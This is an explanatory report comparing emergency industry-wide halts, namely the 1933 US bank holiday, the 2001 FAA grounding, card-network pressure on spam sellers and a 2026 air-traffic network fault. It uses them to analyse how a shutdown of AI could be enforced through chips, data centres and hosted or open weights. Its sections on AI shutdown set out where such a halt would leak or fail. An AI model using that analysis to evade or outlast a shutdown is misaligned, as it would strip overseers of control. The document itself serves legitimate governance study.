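# Chokepoints and diffuse activity in emergency halts of whole industries, and what they mean for shutting down AI

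## What decides whether a halt can be enforced

In a few cases, a government has ordered a whole industry to stop and it has done so within hours. Other orders stayed in force for years while the people they covered carried on elsewhere or by other means.

Both kinds of order had the law behind them, so legal power explains rather little of the difference. The number of people an authority has to reach explains more, as does whether those people share something they cannot work without. The same factors apply to artificial intelligence (AI), and researchers and lawmakers have begun to work out what shutting it down would involve.

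An emergency halt is a government order that an entire industry or activity stop at once, either temporarily or until further notice. Such an order is much easier to enforce where there is a chokepoint, or control point, meaning a person, firm, facility or input that the activity cannot do without and that an authority can command. A supplier is not a chokepoint if its country ignores the order or if customers can quickly replace it. An activity is diffuse when many actors carry it out in many places and share no input that an authority controls.

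Three more terms describe how a halt can fall short. Leakage is the part of the activity that continues in spite of the order, such as card games in back rooms after a government closes every casino in the country. Displacement is activity that moves to another place, country or method because of the order, as when gamblers cross the border or open an account with a foreign website. Rebound is the return of the activity over time, as when the old casinos are taking bets again two years later with the ban still in place. How much displacement matters depends on what the order was for. A government that only wanted casinos off its high streets has succeeded even if the gambling moves abroad, but a government trying to stop a danger that crosses borders gains very little if the activity moves abroad.

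Five questions help to predict how an order will fare.

1. How many actors have to obey? The number that counts is the number at the narrowest point of the activity, which can be far smaller than the number of people taking part.
2. Can the authority see who does not obey? Inspectors can find a large plant from the air or from its electricity supply. They cannot find a file on a private laptop without searching the laptop.
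3. Can the activity move or change form? Portable equipment, a new name for the product or a supplier in another country will each give an operator somewhere to go.
4. Why do operators obey? Some hold a licence that the authority can revoke, or depend on the authority for money or infrastructure. Others fear prosecution. Sometimes operators want the halt themselves, because they share the danger, and then the order needs hardly any policing for as long as the danger seems real.
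5. How long must the halt last? Hiding, moving and finding new suppliers all take time, so an order for three days may succeed where the same order for three years would fail.

### Gatekeepers

Legal scholars have long called the private parties who stand at a chokepoint gatekeepers. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, used the term gatekeeper liability for the liability that the law places on people who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. Accountants and lawyers are the standard examples, since many frauds need a professional's help. Kraakman set four conditions for using gatekeeper liability, and Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applied them to the internet. First, ordinary penalties must have failed to deter serious misconduct. Second, the gatekeepers must lack sufficient reasons of their own to step in. Third, legal rules must be able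 to induce them to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost. Fourth, they must be able and willing to prevent it reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has in the market. The fourth condition is the hardest to meet, because one accountant's refusal doesn't prevent a fraud if another accountant will sign.

Laidlaw (2010) notes in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* that gatekeepers usually do not benefit from the misconduct they can prevent. They therefore lose little by refusing to enable it, unlike a firm that depends on the activity for income. Regulators have since built on this idea with rules, described in *The New Gatekeepers*, that require firms to reserve a contractual right to inspect third parties, and to pressure or punish those they catch in misconduct. But this method requires an intermediary, and Zittrain observed that the newer file-sharing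 networks of the time often had no central website or service that a court could shut down.

### A scattered trade with few banks

A trade can have participants all over the world and still depend on a concentrated input. Email spam is a well-documented case. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) traced one message from October 2010 to delivery. A botnet (a network of hijacked computers) sent an advertisement for Viagra. The link in it used a domain name sold by a Russian registrar, a machine in China directed the browser to a server in Brazil, and the payment page came from Turkey. The bank that took the money was in Azerbaijan. Ten days later a package arrived from Chennai, India. No single police force has authority over all of these steps.

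The researchers looked for the stage of the chain with the fewest providers. Over three months they collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam, sent automated browsers to the sites, and grouped the sites by the similarity of their pages. They traced 69,002 domains selling pharmaceuticals, replica luxury goods or software to only 45 affiliate programmes and store brands. The programmes run the shops and pay spammers a commission. The researchers then attempted 120 purchases, of which 76 were authorised and 56 settled. The card issuer's records showed which bank had handled each payment for the seller, and 13 banks appeared in all. The researchers estimated that three of them handled payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in the spam.

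The 95% is a share of spam advertising, not of sales, which the researchers did not measure. They weighted each programme by the volume of spam that led to its sites, so a programme that sent a lot of spam but sold little counts for too much. They also assumed that all of a programme's sites used the bank identified by the test purchases. Those purchases supported this assumption, with two small exceptions. The figure covers only the three kinds of goods, to which 38% of the collected addresses led. The finding of concentration still holds, because the 76 purchases involved only 13 banks, a small number under any weighting.

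The banks were a chokepoint because they were hard to replace, not only because the business was concentrated in a few of them. A single Russian registrar, NauNet, accounted for almost 40% of the spam-advertised domains, but pressure on it was unlikely to achieve much because other registrars also sold domains, and a new one could cost less than a dollar. A seller who lost a bank account faced days or weeks of checks before getting another, and the researchers could not find even a middleman who would provide one in under five days. Enforcement also required someone with authority over the banks. Many were in countries such as Azerbaijan and Latvia, where it was unclear whether the sales were illegal, so the researchers proposed that the American banks that issued customers' cards refuse to settle certain transactions with banks on a blacklist.

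The pressure that followed came through the card networks. Visa tightened its rules in 2011, and brand owners began to make undercover purchases and report them to the networks, which could fine the seller's bank. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, tracked 40 affiliate programmes through this period with 429 successful orders of their own. In all but a handful of cases, an account that drew a complaint disappeared within 30 days. After 48 such accounts stopped working, the next order went through a different bank in 33 cases and the same bank in five, while in ten cases (21%) no later order succeeded. That was hardly more than the 18% among accounts that stopped working without a complaint. So the complaints mostly displaced sellers rather than stopping them, though the move was expensive because a seller who changed banks was likely to forfeit money that the old bank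 had held back as security.

In counterfeit software, by contrast, one large manufacturer pursued each new account sellers obtained, across all the programmes, and most of the card-based trade collapsed. Two programmes kept their banks by dropping that manufacturer's products and continuing to sell other companies'. The drug sellers faced patchier pressure and concentrated on avoiding detection. Some telephoned new customers or demanded scans of identity papers, which made undercover buying harder, and many disguised their sales in the card records as groceries or cosmetics.

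This was a private campaign that worked through contracts and took months, not an emergency halt. But it shows how much the answer to the third question can depend on the fifth. If a government had been able to cut off the banks for three days, few sellers could have found a replacement in time. Over two years, most found one, except where somebody kept looking for the new accounts.

### Chips, data centres and weights

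An AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large file of numbers. Developers produce the weights by training the model. It processes an enormous amount of text or other data, and after each batch the software adjusts the numbers to make the next results slightly better. Training the most capable models takes weeks or months on many thousands of AI chips, which are processors built for large parallel calculations, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. This kind of computing power is usually called compute.

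The chips training a large AI model have to keep exchanging results, so developers have traditionally put them side by side in data centres with fast internal connections and a large power supply. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest training runs at well above 100 megawatts, roughly the supply of 80,000 households. A site of that size is hard to hide and slow to move. The paper also describes newer methods that let chips in different places train a model together while communicating much less, which may make training less dependent on a few large sites.

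Inference is running a finished model to get answers or actions from it. Running one copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did, although a popular service runs many copies at once.

Whether a halt on AI can be enforced depends heavily on what happens to a model's weights after training. The weights of a hosted model stay on servers the developer chooses, and users reach the model only over a network, so they lose access if the servers stop responding. In Kraakman's terms, such a model has a gatekeeper. Publishing a model's weights for anyone to download, as developers of open-weight models do, removes the gatekeeper. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can then run the model, copy it or train it further without the developer.

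### Four meanings of an AI shutdown

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a catastrophe, accepts that a model on known machines can be switched off. In other cases, the common reply that one can always switch a computer off assumes that somebody can identify the danger in time, trace it to components within reach, and interrupt them without creating a greater hazard. The last of these is doubtful if essential services have come to rely on the components. An order to a whole industry raises a further difficulty, because "shutting down AI" could mean at least four different things.

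The narrowest halt stops hosted services. The order goes to the developers and to the companies whose servers they rent. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a survey of legal powers to interrupt AI, lists such a power in China's 2026 measures on human-like interactive AI services, which allow an order to suspend user registration and stop providing the service. The measures also require app stores to suspend or delist services, which is a traditional form of gatekeeping. Users lose access, but the weights stay on the servers, and the developer can keep running the model for its own purposes unless the order also forbids that.

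A halt to new training would leave every existing model in use. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats restrictions on training, on inference and on post-training (further training that improves a model or adapts it to a task) as separate capacities that a government might need. Which of them matters depends on when the halt comes. If a dangerous model already exists by then, the government has to restrict inference. Barnett and colleagues see compute as the main point of intervention for most of these restrictions.

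Stopping copies already in circulation is harder. Barnett and colleagues warn that once a powerful model's weights are public, preventing their use is very hard. Kryś and colleagues are less pessimistic, because running an open-weight model at scale still takes specialised hardware that most people cannot afford. The two views are compatible, since an order might reach the heavy users of a published model through the data centres they rent but miss a small group with one copy and its own machines. Whether that counts as success depends on how much harm one copy can do.

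Finally, a shutdown could mean stopping AI activity abroad. A government can make a developer on its own territory cut off customers everywhere, but it cannot do this to a foreign developer with its own data centres. To stop that developer, it needs the other government's agreement or control of an input that the other country cannot replace. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate, because a few dozen plants make them. Barnett and colleagues suggest that one state acting alone might even be able to bring about a moratorium on chip production as a last resort. This would limit how much computing power the world adds, but the chips already in foreign data centres would keep running.

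## Grounding all civil aircraft in the United States, September 2001

On the morning of 11 September 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped civil flying throughout the United States. About 4,500 aircraft were in the air when it ordered them all to land, and within a few hours they had done so without an accident. The closure of American banks in 1933 is one of the few other halts that were as fast. The FAA ran the air traffic control system, which airliners could not operate without. Over the following week, the authorities had the most trouble with small aircraft whose pilots did not need a controller to take off.

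### From a regional stop to an empty sky

A single facility, the Command Center in Herndon, Virginia, manages air traffic for the whole United States. Below it, about twenty regional en route centres direct aircraft between airports, and control towers handle take-offs and landings. In 2001 the system had 17,500 controllers and 460 airports with towers, according to AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was 'Organized Mayhem'* (2001), a trade newspaper's account from two weeks after the attacks. More than 15,000 other airports had no tower.

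The halt began in the New York region. By 9:03 a.m. hijackers had flown two airliners into the World Trade Center. At 9:06 the FAA's New York Center ordered a ground stop, which keeps aircraft from taking off, and at 9:08 it directed aircraft already in its airspace to leave. The written order also held back aircraft in the neighbouring Washington and Cleveland regions that were bound for New York. AIN (2007) compiled this sequence from FAA statements and noted that the agency had not identified who first gave the orders.

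The national ground stop followed at about 9:25, but accounts differ on who decided on it. According to AIN, Transportation Secretary Norman Mineta gave a spoken order, FAA Administrator Jane Garvey gave another at 9:26, and at 9:29 she signed a written advisory to every en route centre. The 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 17* says that a manager at the Command Center asked FAA headquarters whether it wanted a national stop, and that the Command Center ordered one itself while the executives were still discussing it. The Commission's version is probably more reliable, because its staff could check officials' recollections against taped conversations from that morning.

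That order left thousands of aircraft in the air. Chris Metts, then the FAA manager responsible for airspace procedures, told Deseret News that officials next discussed whether to stop only heavy aircraft, since the airliners that had crashed were large and on cross-country routes. At 9:42 the Command Center learned from television that an aircraft had hit the Pentagon. Its national operations manager, Ben Sliney, then ordered all FAA facilities to tell every airborne aircraft to land at the nearest airport. Garvey later told Congress that this order came at 9:45. A notice at 10:39 closed all civil airports, and at 11:06 the FAA issued an advisory that, according to Dwyre's *Shutting Down the Sky*, suspended operations in the whole national airspace system. AIN could not tell what this advisory added to the earlier measures.

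Pilots received the order to land by several routes at once. The Command Center passed it to the en route centres, whose controllers radioed it to crews. It also went out over ACARS, a data link that carries text messages to the cockpit, and the airlines repeated it to their own fleets over company networks. Representatives of the airlines' trade association were in the Command Center. Kraus's *Looking Back on 9/11* describes how staff at FAA headquarters set up a conference line to airlines, other agencies and the White House.

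In practice, "the nearest airport" left some room for judgement. Most airliners continued to the first suitable airport, which was usually their destination. Southwest had to divert only three aircraft, while Continental was stricter and ordered 100 diversions. One US Airways flight from Philadelphia to Seattle landed at a tiny airport in Illinois. Gates at the major airports filled within minutes, and later arrivals parked on the taxiways. Metts recalled that officials at first worried about whether an aircraft could take off again from the runway they had in mind, but then dropped the question to get everything down.

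About 120 flights still over the ocean diverted to Canada, 70 to the east coast, 30 to the west and the rest to the provinces between. Others turned back. Air France recalled seven flights, and the Scandinavian airline SAS sent four to Iceland. Two Korean Air jets, diverted from Alaska and low on fuel, landed at Whitehorse in the Yukon, escorted by Canadian fighters. Canada closed its own airspace within an hour of the American order but still let the diverted flights land. Without Canada's help, the United States would have had to admit any aircraft without enough fuel to go home.

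Sources disagree about when the last civil flights landed. Dwyre, an archivist writing from FAA records, gives 12:16 p.m. as the time by which no commercial or private flights remained in the air, about two and a half hours after the order to land. AIN says the last airliner in the continental United States that had been aloft when the order came landed at 2:07 p.m. It also reports an official FAA time of 2:16 p.m. for when all civil flights except emergency ones were down. These definitions overlap too much for all three times to be right. The 12:16 and 2:16 times differ by exactly two hours, so one may be an error for the other, though neither source suggests this. Whichever time is right, Hawaii took longer, and at 10:45 p.m. Honolulu was still receiving passengers on diverted flights from Asia and the Pacific.

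### Why almost every crew complied

An airliner's crew needs a controller's clearance to take off, change altitude and land, so on 11 September FAA controllers were already in contact with nearly every crew the grounding order covered and did not have to search for them. Controllers could also see the aircraft on radar and would have noticed within minutes if a crew ignored the order.

Complying was also easy. Crews train for landing at airports they had not planned to use, and controllers routinely arrange such landings, including fuel dumping for aircraft too heavy to land safely. That day they had to do it for thousands of aircraft at once, but Metts remembered no close calls. Nobody had much reason to resist, either. Pilots and airlines were themselves in danger from further hijackings, and the airlines needed the FAA's permission to operate the next day. Foreign airlines and governments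 stopped flights voluntarily, with 170 cancellations at Tokyo's Narita airport alone.

Limited fuel also helped. An airliner has to land within hours whether or not its crew cooperates, so once the FAA had stopped departures, the remaining flights would have ended by the end of the day even without an order to land. The order brought them down sooner, which was important because hijackers might still have been aboard other aircraft. But few industries have equipment that stops by itself if people are only prevented from restarting it.

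Another reason for the speed was that Sliney, at the control point, had the authority to give the order and did so without waiting for permission. By contrast, getting military help for United 93, the fourth hijacked airliner, required a decision from headquarters. When the Command Center raised the matter at 9:49, the reply was "everybody just left the room". Nobody at headquarters ever asked for military help with that flight, which crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03.

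United 93 was also one of the very few aircraft that the order could not ground. The hijackers had no reason to obey, and they knew how to make an aircraft hard to track. On American 77, the airliner that hit the Pentagon, they switched off the transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft to radar. FAA radar continued to detect the aircraft, but for more than eight minutes the software did not display it to the controllers responsible. When it reappeared, they either thought it had crashed or were searching to the west, along its planned route. It flew east for 36 minutes without anyone noticing. The halt therefore reached everyone except the hijackers, who were the reason for it. It still helped controllers tell harmless aircraft from dangerous ones. Controllers in Boston suspected that Delta 1989, which had left the same airport as the two airliners that struck New York, had also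 been hijacked, until it landed in Cleveland.

### Plans in the archive

The United States once had a plan for clearing its airspace. In 1971 the FAA and Norad, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, adopted SCATANA (Security Control of Air Traffic and Air Navigation Aids), which replaced older Cold War plans with the same purpose. In a confirmed defence emergency, controllers were to send all non-military aircraft to diversion airports. A priority list would then determine who could fly, with the US president and the Canadian prime minister in the first group.

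The armed forces had tried something similar a decade earlier. In three exercises called Sky Shield, they cleared civil aircraft from the skies over Canada and all of the United States except Hawaii so that bombers could simulate a Soviet attack. The first lasted six hours on 10 September 1960. The second, in October 1961, lasted twelve hours, cancelled 2,900 commercial flights and affected 125,000 passengers. The third, in September 1962, was planned to last five and a half hours, but an American B-52 crossed the Pacific barrier too early and put Norad on maximum alert for eight hours.

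These groundings were complete, but the airlines had more than two months' notice of the largest. At least 50 airports displayed airliners that day, and 40,000 people came to look round the new jets at New York's main international airport. Keeping aircraft on the ground on a date set in advance is much easier than landing 4,500 of them without warning. The closest to an unplanned test came in November 1979, when an alert at Norad triggered SCATANA, but the authorities called off the grounding before it took full effect.

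FAA officials probably did not know in 2001 that SCATANA existed, according to a follow-up article in AIN, and the agency retrieved the plan from its own archives afterwards to review it. AIN had first reported that officials carried out the plan's main procedures without invoking it by name. The FAA also seems to have forgotten Sky Shield, since Garvey told Congress that the country had never before grounded all civil aircraft. The agency later acknowledged the three exercises and began to call the 2001 grounding the first "unplanned" one.

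Yet the Command Center's improvised response closely resembled the old plan, probably because of how air traffic control is structured. The only quick way to land every aircraft is to send the order through the centres to the controllers, who pass it to the pilots, and a competent official will work that out even without a written plan. Planning might have made more difference to the reopening, when the FAA had to decide who could fly again and on what conditions.

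### Small aircraft and fields without towers

Pilots fly under one of two sets of rules. Airliners use instrument flight rules, which require a pilot to file a flight plan and follow a controller's clearances. Visual flight rules let a pilot steer by looking out of the window in good weather and, away from busy airspace, fly without speaking to a controller. Much of this visual flying is general aviation, meaning private and business flying, which had about 200,000 aircraft in 2001. Someone with a light aircraft and a grass strip could have taken off on 12 September without the FAA knowing.

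Even the FAA's count of the aircraft in the air was unreliable. The agency first estimated 4,300 and later raised the total to 4,546. But Garvey told Congress that 4,873 aircraft had been flying under instrument rules, and she gave no figure for visual flights. Her figure for instrument flights alone exceeds the FAA's total for all flights, so the two cannot both be right for the same moment.

The FAA could not tell general aviation pilots to stop as easily as it told the airlines. Advisories for them went out only in the early afternoon, and officials acknowledged that it would be hard to prevent visual take-offs from fields without towers. Much of the information travelled by email and the web. The National Business Aviation Association, which represents companies that operate their own aircraft, sent updates to its members, but internet traffic was so heavy that some arrived four hours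 late. Almost nobody could reach the FAA's website until 13 September, when it still listed delays of 15 minutes or less at the 30 major airports.

The government used fighters in place of controllers to enforce the ban. F-15s and F-16s immediately began patrols over New York, Washington and three other cities, and within two days they covered about 20. On 12 September two F-16s escorted a Cessna 185, a single-engined light aircraft, to the ground near Martinsburg, West Virginia. AIN mentions unconfirmed reports of at least a dozen similar cases. Even if all of them are true, that is very few violations for a fleet of 200,000, although any undetected flights would be missing from the count. Presumably most private pilots accepted the reason for the order, and the rest knew they might be intercepted. Interception is expensive, and it could not have coped with thousands of violators.

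Exceptions made the ban harder to police, because an aircraft in the air was no longer automatically suspect and somebody had to check who each one was. From the first day the Command Center let medical, military and police flights through, after taking the reason for the flight and the name and social security number of everyone on board, and gave each aircraft its own radar code. Once it began to release other flights so that airlines could move their crews, some private operators used false call signs to slip in among them. The Command Center repeated its warning that fighters would escort unauthorised aircraft to the ground, and hinted at worse consequences.

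The government was unsure how to handle crop dusters, which fly low over farmland to spray chemicals. According to a day-by-day chronology in AIN (2007), Mineta announced on 13 September that general aviation, including crop dusting, could resume at 11 a.m., then withdrew permission for private flights at about that hour because the FBI and the CIA objected. Crop dusters were flying again on 14 September. Two days later the FAA grounded them immediately, citing credible threats that somebody might use them to spread harmful chemicals. On 18 September it let them fly again, provided that they stayed out of the airspace around the busiest airports. Growers had been predicting crop disease and shortages within weeks.

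### The reopening and its cost

The halt lasted about two days for the airlines. Metts recalled in 2025 that he had kept aircraft on the ground for five and a half days, which better fits some of the private flights. On 12 September the FAA allowed diverted airliners to continue to their original destinations and let airlines reposition empty aircraft. Passenger flights could resume at 11 a.m. on 13 September, but only at airports that had passed an 11-point security check. The first list had 52 airports, and within three hours at least 200 had passed.

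Traffic recovered slowly after flights were allowed to resume. By 4:30 that afternoon 250 commercial aircraft were in the air, but Northwest stopped flying again in the evening after security scares. By the end of 14 September airlines and cargo carriers had made 9,822 flights, about a quarter of the country's normal total for a single weekday. A week after the attacks only 60% of commercial flights had returned.

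Private aircraft came back more slowly. Those flying under instrument rules were allowed to fly again from 14 September, except in zones around New York and Washington. On 18 September private flights under visual rules were still illegal everywhere except Alaska, and Reagan National Airport in Washington remained closed. The FAA first readmitted operators whose passengers, crews and routes it could check, and left pilots it could not track until last.

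The closure and its aftermath were very expensive. Some of the 1.6 million people who flew in the United States on a normal weekday went by train instead. Amtrak, the national passenger railway, carried nearly twice its usual load once it resumed full service on the evening of the attacks. This shift didn't undermine the order's purpose, which was to keep aircraft from being used as weapons, but the airlines lost the business. Continental cut its schedule by 20%, announced 12,000 layoffs and blamed the closure. US Airways planned to lay off 11,000 people, a quarter of its workforce. Midway Airlines, already in bankruptcy proceedings, shut for good and dismissed its last 1,700 employees. Within two days members of the House of Representatives had introduced a bill to give passenger airlines $15 billion.

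It is hard to say how much of these losses came from the halt itself. Passengers were afraid to fly, and new security checks caused long delays, so the airlines would have lost a great deal even if the FAA had never closed the airspace. Air shows' losses are easier to attribute because the ban on visual flights directly stopped the shows. The cancellation of the Reno Air Races cost the city about $40 million in related revenue.

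### The network fault of November 2026

A control point that can stop an industry on purpose can also stop it by accident. At about 3:30 p.m. on 13 November 2026, instability spread through 17 of the FAA's 22 en route centres, and the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, announced a nationwide ground stop. Associated Press' *Trump administration blames 'overloaded' systems for ground stop* (2026) called it the longest in 25 years. Most departures stopped for about five hours. More than 3,500 aircraft were in the air at the time, and at least 827 flights diverted, including 670 that returned to their departure airports. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations but did not attribute all of them directly to the stop.

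The problem came from a very small part of the network. Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that the FAA's early findings traced it to radar equipment in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris had been installing a router. Roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds overwhelmed ageing equipment elsewhere. The network steadied after L3Harris blocked both sites.

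Those involved disagree about what was at fault. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told a House subcommittee that the preliminary root cause was a "bad installation", according to ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026). He said a defect in the main fibre-optic line kept the router from configuring itself properly. L3Harris had blamed an incompatibility between two types of router the day before, and earlier in November the manufacturer had said its device worked as the installer configured it. Duffy also pointed to inadequate monitoring of the network, according to Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*. Bedford admitted he was surprised that one device in a remote place could disrupt traffic across the country, according to the Altoona Mirror's *FAA leader explains air disruption to Congress*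 (2026).

There had been a warning in January 2023, when the FAA stopped departures nationwide after a database of notices to pilots failed. The FAA said files had been deleted unintentionally (CNN, *FAA says unintentionally deleted files are to blame for nationwide ground stop*). Officials found no signs of an attack in either case, but an attacker would have good reason to study both.

The 2026 fault also made a halt harder to enforce, because it caused intermittent gaps in the radar and communications that controllers would need to find every aircraft and tell it to land. More than 3,000 flights still landed safely that afternoon, so the FAA could probably have repeated its 2001 order, though more slowly. If the network had failed completely, the FAA would have had to rely on the airlines' own links to their crews and on aircraft running low on fuel.

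## Closing the banks and calling in gold, 1933

President Franklin D. Roosevelt issued two emergency orders in 1933 under the same clause of the same law. The first, on the night of 5 March, ordered every bank in the United States to close. It took effect by the next morning, about as fast as the airspace closure of 2001, and nearly every bank stayed shut. The second, on 5 April, required people to hand over their gold. The following January, about half of the gold coin that had been outside the government's vaults before the banks closed was still outside them.

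The bank closure in March and the gold order in April both relied on section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act, a 1917 wartime law that allowed the president to regulate or prohibit foreign exchange dealings and the hoarding of gold, silver and currency. Anyone who wilfully broke an order under it faced up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Because bankers and gold owners faced the same penalties, the penalties do not explain why the two orders had such different results.

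### Michigan closes first

A bank lends out most of the money that people deposit, so it cannot repay everyone at once. Depositors who suspect trouble have a reason to withdraw before others do, and if enough of them try, even a sound bank can fail. State governors could interrupt such a run by declaring a "bank holiday", which temporarily closed the banks in their state.

The most important bank holiday was Michigan's. *Recollections of the Banking Crisis in 1933* (Awalt, 1969) describes the events behind it. Awalt was acting Comptroller of the Currency and supervised the national banks, which held federal charters. The Union Guardian Trust Company in Detroit needed a government loan to stay open, and to secure it, Henry Ford's company had to let the government be repaid before the company recovered its own $7.5 million deposit. On 13 February Ford refused, and said he would withdraw $25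 million from another large Detroit bank if the trust company did not open the next day. (Ford's grandson later disputed Awalt's figures for the Ford deposits.) Governor William Comstock closed every bank in the state at about 1 a.m. on 14 February.

The closure worked within Michigan, and Ford could not withdraw his money. Awalt had opposed it because he was sure that a holiday could not be confined to one state, and within three weeks he turned out to be right. In *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?*, Silber (2009) argues that the Michigan holiday set off the panic it was supposed to prevent, because it confirmed people's fear that the banks were unsafe. Currency held by the public rose by about a third, from $5.47 billion on 8 February to $7.25 billion on 8 March.

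The weekly figures suggest a chain of closures rather than a single shock. Currency held by the public rose by only $140 million in the first full week after Michigan's banks closed, but by $1.55 billion in the two weeks after 22 February. On 24 February Maryland's governor, Albert Ritchie, announced a bank holiday for the next day, while insisting that nothing justified the withdrawals. Each new closure gave depositors in other states another reason to withdraw their cash before their own governor closed the banks. The state closures probably do not account for the whole increase, because fears that the government would devalue the dollar were also growing in late February.

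Some governors understood the danger. The governor of Ohio said his state had no need for a bank holiday, and the governor of Indiana denied rumours of one. But Indiana had just passed a law that let its banks limit withdrawals to a tenth of one per cent of a deposit, which for depositors was hardly different from closing the banks.

### Forty-eight states and one signature

By the evening of 4 March every state had closed or restricted its banks. Silber examined a list that the Associated Press compiled that day for the 48 states and the District of Columbia. The Associated Press listed banks as closed in 28 of these places and as partly or mostly closed in ten. In the other 11, banks were open but limited withdrawals, often to 5% of a deposit. Historians' counts of state bank holidays range from about half the states to 35, partly because some governors went to great lengths to avoid the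 word "holiday".

A national order could have replaced this patchwork several days earlier. On 2 March President Herbert Hoover, who had two days left in office, asked the Federal Reserve Board in Washington for a draft proclamation. His attorney general advised him that the authority in the 1917 Act was no more than a "shoe string". Hoover therefore would not sign unless Roosevelt agreed to summon Congress to pass emergency legislation, and Roosevelt would not commit to anything before taking office at noon on 4 March. While they were deadlocked, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lost more than $200 million in gold and $150 million in currency on 3 March alone, according to Awalt.

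That night the Board tried to have the banks closed state by state before they opened on Saturday morning. As Awalt remembered it, the governor of Illinois would not act before New York did, and New York's governor, Herbert Lehman, would not act until a responsible authority in his state asked him to. *Was the Bank Holiday of 1933 Caused by a Run on the Dollar?* (Wigmore 1987) reports that the large New York banks did not want to request a closure and had told Lehman they would sooner "take their beating". The state's superintendent of banks refused to make the request for them, and the banks and the New York Reserve Bank eventually made it together. The governor of Pennsylvania was in Washington and did not answer his telephone or his door, so officials sent a fire engine to wake him at about five in the morning.

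Roosevelt's order needed only one signature. *Proclamation 2039* (Roosevelt, 1933) gives the time of signing as 1 a.m. on Monday 6 March, though historians usually date it to Sunday 5 March. It covered all "banking institutions", which it defined to include credit unions, building and loan associations, anyone else who did banking business, and the Federal Reserve Banks themselves. They could not pay out deposits, make loans, deal in foreign exchange, send money abroad, or release gold, silver or currency in any way. The holiday was due to end on 9 March, but that day Roosevelt extended it until further notice in *Proclamation 2040* (1933). Congress settled the doubts about its legality the same day by amending section 5(b) to cover peacetime emergencies and retroactively approving the president's actions (Congressional Research Service, *Presidential Emergency Powers*).

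The timing made the order easier to obey. Most banks had been closed or restricted on Saturday and none opened on Sunday, so they could comply by staying closed on Monday instead of halting business in progress.

### How clearing works

The country had nearly 17,800 commercial banks at the start of 1933, far more than federal officials could have watched one by one, but a bank cannot do much business alone.

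In 1933, when a shopkeeper deposited a customer's cheque written on a different bank, the shopkeeper's bank had to collect the money from the customer's bank. In larger cities, bank clerks met every day at a clearing house to exchange the cheques they held on one another and work out the net amount each bank owed. The banks then paid only those net amounts. Banks that belonged to the Federal Reserve System could pay by transferring balances they kept at one of its twelve regional Reserve Banks, which also collected cheques between cities. Thousands of small banks did not belong to the system, but they could use its services indirectly through larger banks that did.

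Member banks also got their cash from the Reserve Banks. A member bank that ran short of notes could draw down its balance at its Reserve Bank or borrow against its loans and bonds, and the Reserve Bank would ship the notes.

A bank that defied the holiday could not have collected cheques written on closed banks or replaced the notes it paid out, and as the only open bank in town it would have attracted every worried depositor. Its money would probably have run out soon. By Wigmore's figures, the large New York banks had $0.7 billion in cash and Federal Reserve balances against $5.8 billion in demand deposits and borrowings from the Reserve Bank, or about 12%. They owned another $5 billion in bonds and loans that they could normally have turned into cash, but with the Reserve Banks and the stock exchanges closed, there was hardly anyone to sell to or borrow from.

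### Why the banks stayed shut

A bank that defied the closure would have had to shut within days because it depended on the Reserve Banks, but it could probably have opened on the first morning. On 4 March none of the Reserve Banks opened, and Governor Lehman had declared a holiday in New York. At least two banks in New York City still opened, the Sterling National Bank and the National Bank of Far Rockaway. They may not have been disobeying. The *New York Times*, which Silber quotes, reported that they "did not avail themselves" of the holiday, as if it were optional. Their names also suggest that both were national banks, supervised from Washington, so they may have doubted that a governor could close them. The national proclamation was mandatory and came from Washington, so neither excuse applied to it, and Awalt does not mention any bank that defied it.

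For most banks the proclamation was a relief. A closed bank can't lose its cash in a run, and a manager whose neighbours had already closed had good reason not to be the only one open. The large New York banks were stronger, because their liquid assets had fallen by only 10% since 1 February, but even they seem to have objected mainly to the embarrassment. The chairman of their clearing house had urged the superintendent to ask for a holiday on his own initiative, to save the prestige of the banks and of the New York Reserve Bank.

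Licensing became important only at the end of the first week. An executive order of 10 March empowered the Treasury secretary to let member banks reopen, and the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Banking Holiday of 1933* (1933) passed the order on to the banks in its district. Each member bank had to apply through its Reserve Bank, while state authorities decided about other banks (Friedman and Schwartz, *New Deal Changes in the Banking Structure and Monetary Standard*, 1980). Supervisors had always been able to keep an individual bank closed, and Awalt had told colleagues on 13 February that he would not let the two large Detroit banks open the next day. Under the new order, a bank stayed closed unless an official allowed it to open.

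The licences were a harder test of the control point than the holiday. When the holiday ended on 15 March, about 11,900 banks had permission to open and more than 5,400 did not. The banks without licences held about $4 billion in deposits and had to remain closed while their competitors did business. Many of their owners must have wanted to open, but an unlicensed bank could not expect cash from a Reserve Bank, and depositors knew that the government had not passed it. About 3,300 of these banks eventually obtained licences, and the other 2,100 closed for good or merged with others. The restriction was less strict in practice, because officials allowed many unlicensed banks to take new deposits if they kept them separate from the old ones.

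So in the first week, the banks probably stayed closed mainly because it was in their own interest. Once that was no longer true for thousands of them, the authorities kept those banks closed through their control over licences and cash.

### Cash, scrip and permitted payments

People could still pay each other while the banks were closed. The run had left the public with more currency than ever by the time the holiday began, and people who had hoarded it could spend it. Payments by cheque were harder to replace.

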